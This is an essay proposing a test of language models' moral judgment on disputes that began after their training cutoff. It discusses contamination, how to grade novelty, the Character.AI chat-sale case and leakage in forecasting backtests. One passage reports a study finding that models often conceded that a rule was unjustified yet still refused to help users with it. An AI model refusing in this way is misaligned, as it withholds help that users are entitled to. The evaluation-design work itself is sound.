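# Testing AI moral judgment on controversies that arose after the training cutoff

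## Why test moral judgment on disputes a model has not seen

One proposed way to test the moral judgment of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is to ask them about moral disputes that began after their training data ends. The models then cannot simply repeat what people have already written about those disputes. Forecasting tournaments work on the same principle, because contestants give probabilities for events that have not happened yet and cannot look up the answers. The test evaluates normative judgments, which are judgments about what people ought to do or may do, or about whom to blame or praise, together with the reasons for them.

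As of December 2026, no published benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) seems to do all of this. Several studies do parts of it, and the full procedure is a proposal that combines those parts.

### Recall and judgment

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare the finished model to a die with billions of sides. Each side carries a possible next word, and likelier words get more sides. The program rolls the die, adds the resulting word to the text and rolls again. Developers also adjust the model so that its answers satisfy human raters. Training requires an enormous amount of text, and developers have to stop collecting it at some point. The training cutoff is the date after which no new material should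 appear in the training data.

Testing whether a model has learned a skill rather than memorized the answers requires a held-out set, meaning test items that were not in its training data. Teachers keep exam questions out of the textbook for the same reason. A test is contaminated when the training data includes its items or discussion of them. Moral dilemmas are at risk of contamination as soon as someone publishes them. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) includes its own scenarios and warns that the performance of post-2026 models on them should not count as out-of-sample evidence.

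The trolley problem is the extreme case of a dispute that models have already seen. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would pull the lever but would not push the man. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of eight models endorsed pulling the lever and one declined to choose. Like people, the models mostly reversed themselves when the case required using a person as an instrument. These verdicts are sensible, but a program that only continued the usual discussion of trolleys, of which there is a great deal, would also produce them. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) treats even the opening words "You know the Trolley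 Problem" as a possible confound, since the name may trigger a trained default, and adds a version that describes the tracks without naming the puzzle.

Julia Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 roadmap in *Nature*, describe the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A familiar answer does not prove recall, because someone who has thought hard about the trolley problem may well pull the lever too. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs test items on which they predict different answers.

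Schröder and colleagues took 30 short moral scenarios from published psychology studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, to change the meaning while keeping the text nearly the same. For example, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". The researchers had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both. The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at .97 to .99 on the original scenarios, but only at roughly .5 to .64 on the reworded ones. The average human rating of the beard scenario went from −2.94 to +0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, went from −3.90 to −3.82. GPT-4o-mini also rated campaigning to free "rightfully" convicted prisoners about as highly as campaigning to free wrongfully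 convicted ones. Across all the scenarios, human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

The models in that experiment are old now, and the ratings from two of them, Llama 3.1 and a version of it that other researchers had tuned on psychology data, shifted more than those from the OpenAI models. The experiment therefore does not show that a current model would fail on the beard item. Memory is also only one possible explanation, since a model may take an odd sentence for a misprint, although the instructions said that strange wording was not an error. The lesson about method still applies to newer models. The tested models agreed almost perfectly with people on published items even though their ratings barely depended on what the items meant, and measuring agreement alone would not have revealed this.

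### Judging, predicting and acting

A model's correlation with human ratings measures how well it predicts people's moral judgments. A good pollster can predict how a town will vote on adding fluoride to its water without having a sound opinion on whether it should. Tests of moral judgment tend to conflate judging well, predicting how people will judge, and acting on one's judgment, but a model could be strong at any one of these and weak at the others.

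Delphi is the standard example of treating a model that predicts moral judgments as one that can make them. Its makers trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, and it became good at giving answers that many people find intuitive. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected to the narrow range of people behind the data, especially because the makers presented the model as a future source of moral judgment when it had learned to describe the judgments in its dataset. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the *Nature* roadmap, makes a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. He proposes testing models partly with questions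 they have not seen before.

The philosopher Seth Lazar provides the most useful vocabulary for describing the gap between judging and acting. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and divides it into two parts. Analytical competence is recognising and understanding reasons, and so knowing which actions they support. Behavioural competence is being disposed to take those actions. Someone can have the first without the second, and know the right thing but not do it, or have the second without the first, and do it by instinct but be very bad at explaining why. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found an example of the first case in language models, which often engaged with the reasons why a rule did not deserve obedience but still declined to help a user get round it.

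A test that presents a written dispute and collects a written answer measures analytical competence, but it is debatable whether that is the part of moral judgment to worry about. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects advanced systems to become capable of good ethical reasoning more or less by default, and thinks getting them to use it is the harder problem. Lazar concedes that work on analytical competence might not improve behaviour, but points out that any safeguard on an AI agent, inside the model or outside it, will need some automated system that can tell which reasons apply. That seems right, and it makes analytical competence necessary, but it doesn't resolve Carlsmith's worry about getting systems to use it.

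*Position* (2026) distinguishes whether models share human moral priorities from whether they can work out what those priorities require in practice, and argues that evaluators have neglected the second question. An older result suggests why this second ability needs its own test. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Lazar's lab, reports that the abstract values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed explained between 1 and 10 percent of the variation in their verdicts on concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. New controversies can test this ability because the parties usually agree that a value such as privacy is important but disagree about what it requires.

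### What existing evaluations measure

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) gives the fullest picture of current practice. It surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, a literature that was doubling about every fourteen months. All but one of the papers test models on their verdicts about cases. In 66 of the 69 (96 percent), the set of cases is fixed, and *Beyond Verdicts* notes that newer models may have trained on the widely available ones. Artificial dilemmas appear in 37 papers and real-life cases in 14. To score the verdicts, 52 papers compare them with a reference answer, such as the votes of crowd workers or the opinion of experts. Only 10 assess whether a verdict is reasonable regardless of whether it matches.

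Snoswell and colleagues object most strongly to how test cases are presented. A researcher who summarizes a situation in a paragraph leaves in little except the morally relevant facts, and they reckon that this does 99 percent of the model's work for it. They judged that only one paper in the collection gave models a raw stream of information from which to pick the relevant facts. They also found no paper that checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict, and only three that tested whether a model can tell when it needs to know more. They doubt the reference answers too, because reasonable people disagree on most moral questions of any complexity. They would have evaluators ask of models what people ask of one another: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons, consistency across similar cases, and understandable mistakes.

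The survey's searches ended in July 2025, and some of the evidence has changed since. In an early experiment with twelve cases, *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models generally beat non-expert humans on standard vignettes, but that several did worse than the humans on new scenarios where the relevant facts were buried in irrelevant detail. A larger follow-up, described in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), used 1,000 machine-generated vignettes to check whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that should make no moral difference. Lazar reports that irrelevant detail no longer interfered. Lazar allows that the test may be too easy, though one very small model failed it.

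So new wording alone doesn't make cases much harder for the best current models. But the generator behind those 1,000 vignettes combines familiar types of moral concern with familiar areas of social life. Although the text of each case is new, someone has usually already argued out the question it raises.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Models in use face questions that nobody has argued through. Developers increasingly deploy them as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and the range of choices an agent may face grows much faster than anyone can write rules to cover it. Lazar concludes that any set of instructions will be incomplete and will need interpreting on the spot. Carlsmith gives the example of manipulation. People formed their rough sense of when persuasion becomes manipulation by dealing with other people. An AI system that can predict in detail how a listener will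 respond to each possible phrasing is in a position no parent, teacher or advertiser has occupied. It may also have no neutral way to ask the listener for guidance, since the phrasing of the question would steer the reply. A person or a model then has to decide how the old concept applies to the new case.

Such uses require good judgment that carries over to unfamiliar cases, and good results on familiar ones are weak evidence that it does. Machine learning models in general have trouble with inputs unlike their training data, but there is little evidence about moral judgment in particular. Lazar's lab tested the coherence of models' preferences between pairs of statements and found it lower for statements that the lab classified as further from what post-training covers. Lazar hypothesizes that the model's trained character weakens as statements get further from that material, but this has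 yet to be tested.

### The proposal in outline

Suppose a model's training data ends in January, and in June an insurer starts offering lower premiums to customers who let it listen to their homes for signs of illness. People argue over the scheme. The training data includes many arguments about privacy and insurance, but nothing about this scheme.

1. Freeze the model. The evaluators choose one fixed version, note its training cutoff, and allow no updates or web searches.
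2. Collect later disputes. Under a rule they have written down in advance, the evaluators assign each dispute an emergence date, on which it counts as having begun, and keep those that began after the cutoff.
3. Describe them. For each dispute the evaluators write a briefing, a text that gives the facts the model cannot know: what the insurer records, who can refuse, what refusing costs.
4. Record the answers. The model gives a verdict with reasons, and the evaluators store both with a date. They put the same briefing to a panel, the people whose judgments will serve for comparison.
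5. Score. The evaluators set the model's verdicts beside the panel's and mark its reasons separately.

Evaluators can run a prospective test, in which they record the model's answers before the outcome or the public debate exists, or a backtest, in which they ask the model to answer questions about past disputes as of an earlier date.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) is a partial precedent. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts from January to March 2025 to reduce overlap with known training data. This is the second step on a small scale, applied to private conflicts instead of public controversies.

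Unlike forecasting, this procedure has no events to score answers against. If the question is whether a central bank will raise interest rates by 1 March, everyone's probabilities can be scored on that date. No event will settle whether the insurer is doing wrong. A court may rule against the scheme, or the public may get used to it, but asking a model to forecast either would again test prediction. Carlsmith makes the general point that one can check a method of political or technological forecasting by grading its older or shorter-range predictions, whereas in ethics "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". One can find out what people later came to agree on, and agreement after long argument may be some evidence, but it does not settle whether they were right.

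Scoring is the hardest part of the design because the disputes are unresolved. It is also hard to decide which disputes count as new, since hardly any are entirely new. The dispute over the insurer, for example, reuses old arguments about consent and surveillance. A rule strict enough to exclude every such precedent would leave nothing to test, but a lax one would admit the trolley problem with new details. Another problem is leakage, which is any route by which later information reaches the model and improves its score. Training data and web search are the obvious routes, but someone who already knows how the debate went can also reveal it through the wording of a briefing.

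Panel members will almost certainly disagree, because the test uses controversial disputes. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models match human judgments where people largely agree but fail to capture the spread of opinion where people are divided. Scoring a model by the panel's majority view would therefore discard much of the panel's opinion, and would also reward the model for predicting the majority's answer. Grading the model's reasons avoids both problems, but requires deciding who is qualified to grade them. Lazar's lab came to distrust human raters' simple preferences between answers, because length and style so often sway the raters.

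## What counts as a new controversy

A dispute may be new to a model only in the sense that it arose after the training cutoff. In 2023 a man asked a newspaper whether he should tell his spouse about a secret trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month. His letter could not have been in the training data of a model with a 2021 cutoff. But people have long written about secrets between spouses, and a model trained on enough of that writing could answer him by applying it to the details of his case.

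Evaluators can sort disputes into three grades of novelty. The first is a new case of an old question, which differs from earlier cases only in its particulars, as the trust fund does. The second is an old question changed by new facts, where some of the earlier arguments depended on a fact that no longer holds. Arguments about ghostwriting, for example, partly concern a ghostwriter who did the work and gave up the credit. That part doesn't apply when a program drafts the letter, but the worry about misleading the reader remains. The third, which is rare, is a new question, where almost none of the earlier arguments apply, usually because a concept they rely on no longer has a clear application. Mechanical ventilators raised one in the 1950s, when doctors began to see patients whose hearts kept beating although their brains had permanently stopped working. Hardly anyone had needed to ask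 whether such a patient was alive, because until then the heart had soon stopped too.

To assign a grade, an evaluator can find the nearest earlier dispute, list its arguments, and substitute the new names. If the arguments still work as written, the item is a new case. If some fail because of a fact in the briefing, it is a changed question. If hardly any work, or there is no earlier dispute, it is a new question. Changed and new questions differ by degree, and two careful people could grade the item about the ventilator patients differently.

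If a controversy arose after the training cutoff, the model can't have memorized a discussion of that specific case, such as a dispute involving a particular trust fund and marriage, but it may still have memorized the argument the case raises.

### An early test on advice columns

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, ran an early test of this kind. They took 20 dilemmas that readers had sent to "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* advice column. The column published them between May and August 2023 with answers by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4 with a September 2021 cutoff that OpenAI had not modified since March 2023, so neither the letters nor Appiah's answers could have been in its training data. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study is now useful mainly for its design.

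The researchers told GPT-4 that it was an ethicist answering readers' questions and showed it one of Appiah's replies, on an unrelated dilemma, as a style sample. They adjusted these instructions until the answers resembled Appiah's in length and layout, then generated one answer to each dilemma. Three groups rated the advice: 100 people recruited online, 90 MBA students at the Wharton School, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some raters in each group saw one answer at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. The others saw both answers, without being told their source, and chose the more useful one.

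| Raters | Average score, Appiah | Average score, GPT-4 | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online raters | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

The paper's text mistakenly gives the number of MBA choices as 251. The correct total, which appears in the paper's tables, is 263, with 135 choices for GPT-4 and 128 for Appiah.

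The scores were tied, and only the online raters showed a statistically significant preference when they had to choose. The experts' 55 percent doesn't establish that they were indifferent, because the margin of error for 110 choices is about nine points either way, and it is wider still because only 12 people made them. The experts may have shared the online raters' preference for GPT-4 or leaned slightly towards Appiah.

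The 20 columns appeared too late to be in GPT-4's training data, but Terwiesch and Meincke think it highly likely that the model had trained on Appiah's earlier work. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch says that the model "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". The study therefore probably compared Appiah with a model trained on many of his earlier answers to similar letters.

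It is also unclear what the ratings measure, even apart from the effect of a fluent style. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in the same article that a quick reader may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. Terwiesch and Meincke concede a similar point, that averaging the ratings penalizes controversial advice, which is sometimes the most valuable.

When the 20 dilemmas are sorted by grade, 18 look like new cases of old questions, so their dates did little to ensure that the controversies were new. Readers asked about people who claim a spot on the beach and then leave, about a friend who mistreats nannies, and about what they owe an estranged father. Two letters concern tickets for Taylor Swift concerts, but people argued about resale at a markup and how to divide scarce goods among friends long before those concerts. One couple wondered whether climate change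 made it wrong to have children. New facts changed that old question, but they did so before 2021, and newspaper writers had already debated it at length.

The remaining two are better candidates. A college department chair asked about using ChatGPT for administrative tasks and whether to cite it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year after GPT-4's training data ended. Another reader felt conflicted about friends who were taking the diabetes drug semaglutide to lose weight, and expected to have to comment on their appearance. Many familiar arguments about dieting depend on effort and willpower, and the drug changes how much of either a person needs. Both are changed questions, and none of the 20 dilemmas raised a new one.

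Terwiesch and Meincke's published averages cover all 20 dilemmas, so they don't show whether GPT-4 did worse on these two. Separate figures would not have helped much, because the online raters made only about 26 comparisons per dilemma. That gives about 52 for the pair, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Two dilemmas are also a very small sample of changed questions, however many people rate them.

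### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Public controversies can look newer than private dilemmas because they involve new companies and technology. A dispute from autumn 2026 is a useful test of that impression. The company behind Character.AI, a service where people hold long conversations with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and set an auction of its assets for 1 December (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The assets included users' chats. In mid-November the company named an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered $10 million. The signed contract, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without new consent from users. The company's assurances in the contract about users' privacy were to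 lapse when the sale closed.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. They pointed to a line in the privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They also complained that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

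The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July while looking for a buyer. It also quoted the chatbot assuring a user that it would share nothing without explicit permission. Smalley (2026) reports the filing in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* and quotes Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who thinks customers should at least have to opt in. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. The company trains its models on users' conversations, and deleting a child's chats does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from them.

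The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company then denied, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, but data from the accounts of users under 18 would not. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

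Much of this had happened before, when 23andMe, which sold DNA tests to consumers, went bankrupt in March 2025. That June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop it selling genetic data without customers' consent, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of States Sue 23andMe to Block Sale of Personal Genetic Data* (2025). 23andMe, too, had changed its privacy policy, amending it in June 2022 to mention a possible sale in bankruptcy. The court's privacy ombudsman could not be certain that the sale complied with the company's policies, especially for customers who had joined before that change. The ombudsman thought the best solution for privacy was to ask every customer for separate consent, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*.

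The judge approved the sale anyway, for $305 million, to 23andMe's co-founder and a related nonprofit (Bloomberg Law, *23andMe Wins Approval of $305 Million Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025). In the ruling, the judge described the deal as a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense" (quoted in OPB, *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder*, 2025). Character.AI made nearly the same point in its denial a year and a half later.

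Training data that ended in early 2026 could cover the whole 23andMe dispute but none of the Character.AI one. A model trained on that data could still give an answer about Character.AI that most panels would find sensible, by reusing the arguments from the 23andMe articles with "chats" in place of "genetic data" and recommending separate consent.

23andMe's buyer pledged to let customers continue deleting their data, whereas the Smirks and Pangs contract contained no such duty. That makes the Character.AI deal worse for users, but the old arguments already cover it. The chatbot's assurance of confidentiality is more interesting, since a DNA kit does not answer questions about privacy. Whether the company owes users what its chatbot promised them is probably a changed question rather than a new one, because in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information about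 fares that its website chatbot had given a customer.

Trained models raise another changed question, because deleting a record from a database may leave a model trained on it unchanged. This question also has precedents. Jones describes how the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, secured a 2022 order requiring WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) to destroy any models built from data that one of its programs had collected from young children.

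One news story can contain questions of different grades, so evaluators should grade each question separately. They could write three items from this story. One, on whether the buyer may take the chats without asking users again, is a new case. The other two, on the chatbot's promise and on what happens to the trained models, are changed questions.

### A rule for the emergence date

It is hard to say when the Character.AI dispute began. The company was already considering a sale in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. RoboRhythms responded to the same news with a blog post, *Character AI looking for a buyer or new funding*, which raised the concern that users might lose their privacy in a sale. An evaluator who looks for the first mention would date the dispute to that post, while one who waits for national coverage might choose November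 2026. Many models have a cutoff between those two dates.

One possible rule has three parts.

1. First appearance. Find the earliest dated public document in which a named person or body objects to, or defends, a specific act that someone has carried out or formally proposed. Speculation about what might happen does not count. The date of this document is the emergence date, unless the next step gives an earlier one.
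2. Volume of discussion. Count the independent documents that argued the same question in anticipation. If their number passed a ceiling before the first appearance, use the date on which it did so. The evaluators set the ceiling in advance, at 20 documents, say.
3. Nearest earlier dispute. Name it, date it, and use it to assign the grade. It does not move the emergence date.

The figure of 20 is a guess. The amount of training text a model needs to learn a line of argument presumably varies with the model and the argument.

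Under this rule, the Character.AI dispute began on 14 October 2026, two days after the bankruptcy filing, when a coalition of states filed a notice of concern about the company's privacy practices. Nguyen (2026) announced the notice in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*. The blog post speculated about a sale that nobody had formally proposed, so it counts only towards the ceiling of 20 such posts, and the total is still well below that. Evaluators could use the dispute to test a model whose training data ended that spring. A margin of some months would be wise because stated cutoff dates are unreliable.

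The rule is harder to apply to controversies with a long history. Bankrupt companies have been trying to sell customer data for decades. Inside Privacy's *Texas AG Objections to Transfer of Personal Data* recounts that in 2000 Toysmart.com tried to sell a database of 250,000 customers after promising never to share their information, and the Federal Trade Commission and most state attorneys general sued. Regulators raised similar questions about the bookseller Borders in 2011. The current dispute can accurately be described as one over selling customers' data in bankruptcy, which makes it 26 years old and too old for any language model, or as one over selling Character.AI's chats, which makes it less than two months old. The rule dates the controversy by the narrow description and accounts for its history in the grade. Without the grade, evaluators could make almost anything look new by describing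 it narrowly enough.

Gene-edited babies show why the rule has to count anticipatory discussion. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Scientists and ethicists had already argued for years about editing human embryos, and some had publicly called for a moratorium in 2015. Counting that discussion dates the controversy to 2015 at the latest. If only first appearances counted, it would date from November 2018 and would wrongly seem new for a model with training data up to 2017.

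The rule is probably too strict for semaglutide. American regulators approved the drug for weight loss in June 2021, three months before GPT-4's training data ended, and somebody very likely objected that summer. The rule would therefore date the dispute to 2021 and drop the semaglutide letter from Terwiesch and Meincke's set, even though most of the public argument came later and the training data can have contained little of it. Losing such slow-growing disputes is a drawback, but it seems better for the rule to be too strict than too loose, because dropping a usable item only makes the set smaller, while a contaminated item can raise a model's score without anyone noticing.

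Finding the nearest earlier dispute can also help distinguish between similar controversies. In October 2026, according to Smalley, members of Congress expressed alarm at Google's offer to buy the personal data of employees of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines for $10 million to train models. Like the Character.AI case, in which the first filings were made that same month, this dispute concerned the sale of personal data by a bankrupt company. But the 23andMe arguments rest heavily on what a privacy policy told customers, and employees hand over their data on different terms. The Spirit dispute is therefore a better candidate for a changed question than the main issue in the Character.AI case.

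### Strict and loose standards of novelty

If evaluators accept only changed and new questions, they will have very few items. "The Ethicist" supplied 20 dilemmas in four months, and only one or two were changed questions, depending on whether semaglutide counts. At that rate, collecting 50 would take between eight and seventeen years, and the model under test would be obsolete long before then. An advice column is probably a poor source, and choosing a source is itself a problem, but new questions will be scarce anywhere.

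If evaluators accept every dispute that began after the cutoff, they will have plenty of items, but a model may pass by repeating the usual arguments and verdict it memorized for disputes of that type, with the names changed. For example, it could reuse those from the 23andMe dispute to answer the main question about Character.AI.

One reply is that people judge by analogy too. Common-law judges routinely reason from precedent, and the attorneys general in the Character.AI case cited earlier Federal Trade Commission orders. Nobody would say they lacked judgment because they had a precedent. If only unprecedented questions counted, few human verdicts would qualify as moral judgment either.

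This reply seems right, but it does not make new cases good evidence, because on a new case the template usually gives the same answer as a careful reading of the briefing. Someone with good judgment uses an analogy and also notices where it stops fitting. In the 23andMe dispute, a customer's right to delete data was an important safeguard. An answer that recommends only deletion for Character.AI's users overlooks the models already trained on their data. Changing the question can expose that kind of mistake, as the reworded scenarios of Schröder and colleagues did.

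Evaluators can keep all the items if they report the results by grade. Suppose a set contains 40 new cases and 10 changed questions, and a model gives acceptable answers to 36 of the new cases and 6 of the changed questions. The pooled result is 84 percent, but the model scored 90 percent on the new cases and only 60 percent on the changed questions.

A gap like that would not prove that the model relies on templates, because the changed questions may be harder. Evaluators could check this by having people answer the same items and marking their answers the same way. If people's scores fall just as far, difficulty is the likelier explanation. Two people should also independently grade how new each item is before anyone sees the model's answers. Otherwise they might decide a question was old because the model did well on it.

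## What forecasting tournaments do to keep answers out of reach

Dating a controversy accurately protects a test only if the model has no access to anything written after that date. Organizers of forecasting tournaments face the same problem, and several of their precautions would suit a test on moral disputes.

### How a tournament works

The organizers post a question about something that has not happened yet, such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing before 15 March, and contestants answer with a probability. At a fixed time the organizers close the question and store the answers with their dates, and after that nobody can change them. The question resolves when the company files or the deadline passes, and the organizers then score the answers. They often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event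 happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 80 percent scores 0.04 if the company files and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described an almost fully automated tournament for language models. Every night a program gathers questions from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. It also generates questions from databases using templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least a tenth. Every other week the organizers release a sample of these questions. In the original design, they chose the sample ten days before forecasts were due so that they could also survey people, but teams entering models received it only 24 hours before the deadline. The sample had 1,000 questions, too many for any team to answer by hand in that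 time. Rounds now have 500 questions, half from markets and half from databases, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the scores.

Because the outcomes are still unknown, the organizers don't have to rely on what a developer says about a model's cutoff.

In ForecastBench's first results, from 2024, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) were the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.096. The median forecast of the general public scored 0.121 and the best model 0.122. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the new systems are being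 compared with forecasts people made in 2024. The institute had itself listed this as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds a tournament for AI bots three times a year, with 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes each time. In spring 2026 it posted a new question every two hours and closed each one after an hour and a half. Ten professional forecasters also answered about a third of the questions. They had three days for each, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

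The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of professionals by the probability each gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots' score against the professionals was −20, which on a yes-or-no question corresponds to giving the true answer about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the score was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the latest season, a difference far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular contest among human forecasters.

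### Why researchers use backtests

Live tournaments are too slow for a researcher who wants to compare several versions of a system this week. A new entry appears on ForecastBench's main ranking only after 50 days, and some of the original questions had deadlines ten years away.

The usual alternative is a backtest, in which the model answers as of an earlier date and the researcher can score it at once. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025; published at ICLR 2026), Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe how later information leaks into such tests. They argue that leakage could have produced the published results and that readers therefore have little reason to trust those results, though they do not prove that it produced any particular one.

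They also note that backtests are getting harder to run. The questions must resolve between the model's cutoff and the day of the test, and that window is narrowing because developers release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. A shorter window leaves fewer questions, all of them about events soon after the cutoff.

Moral backtests are tempting for a different reason. Evaluators would otherwise have to wait for new disputes to arise, rather than for existing ones to resolve, and changed questions are scarce. Looking back over a year yields a year's supply immediately, but it also opens every leakage route that Paleka and colleagues describe.

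### Deducing the answer from the question

In 2021, a forecaster could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Suppose a researcher reuses that question in a 2025 backtest that includes only questions that have already resolved. The queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could have resolved only if she had died. A model given the test date can therefore deduce that she died, without any information about her health.

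Paleka and colleagues looked for this flaw in earlier datasets. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues required no forecasting because they concerned events that had resolved early. For example, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 could have resolved by 2024 only if a war had broken out. At least 10 percent of the questions in a dataset by Tao and colleagues were trivial for the same reason. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test.

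Questions written after the event are worse because they can give away the answer. Dai and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. One question was whether anyone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that a body was found. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of the dataset consists of such overly specific questions, though they call the estimate subjective.

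For their other, more objective check, they trained a small language model from 2021 to answer from the wording of the questions alone. Its original training data could not have included any of the events. It answered over 80 percent of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. On questions people had posted on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55 and 59 percent right.

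In a moral test, the choice of cases can likewise reveal the answer. An evaluator looking back will remember the schemes that caused an outcry and forget the many that nobody minded. A model that recognizes a test about moral controversies can infer that people objected to whatever the briefing describes, and can write a worried answer without weighing the details. In the example of the insurer that listens to its customers' homes, it would advise against the scheme however good the safeguards were.

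The leak is larger if the evaluators, wanting an answer to score against, keep only disputes on which opinion has since settled. Practices that people came to accept tend to drop out of the news, so the settled disputes that evaluators think of will mostly be ones that ended in condemnation. A model can then score well by answering "this was wrong" to every item.

Evaluators can reduce both problems by choosing items before they know how the public will react, and by including comparable schemes that drew little objection. They can also use the small-model check. If a program given only each item's title can predict the panel's verdicts, the choice of items has made the verdicts too easy to guess.

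### Search engines and date limits

Many forecasting systems search the web, so a backtest has to hide pages published after the chosen date. Researchers usually rely on the date filters of ordinary search engines. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested those filters on about 390 Metaculus questions. For each question, they set the filter to the day it opened, fetched roughly 100 pages, and had a language model grade each page for information from after that day. The model's grades matched those of human annotators on 76 percent of a sample, and most disagreements were by one grade.

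| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page containing major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

Later information leaked through in several ways. Editors had kept updating a missile database from 2017, so it listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 contained no later information itself, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A subtler leak came from a CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran, which ran to 2025 and included no war, so a model could infer that there had not been one by 2024.

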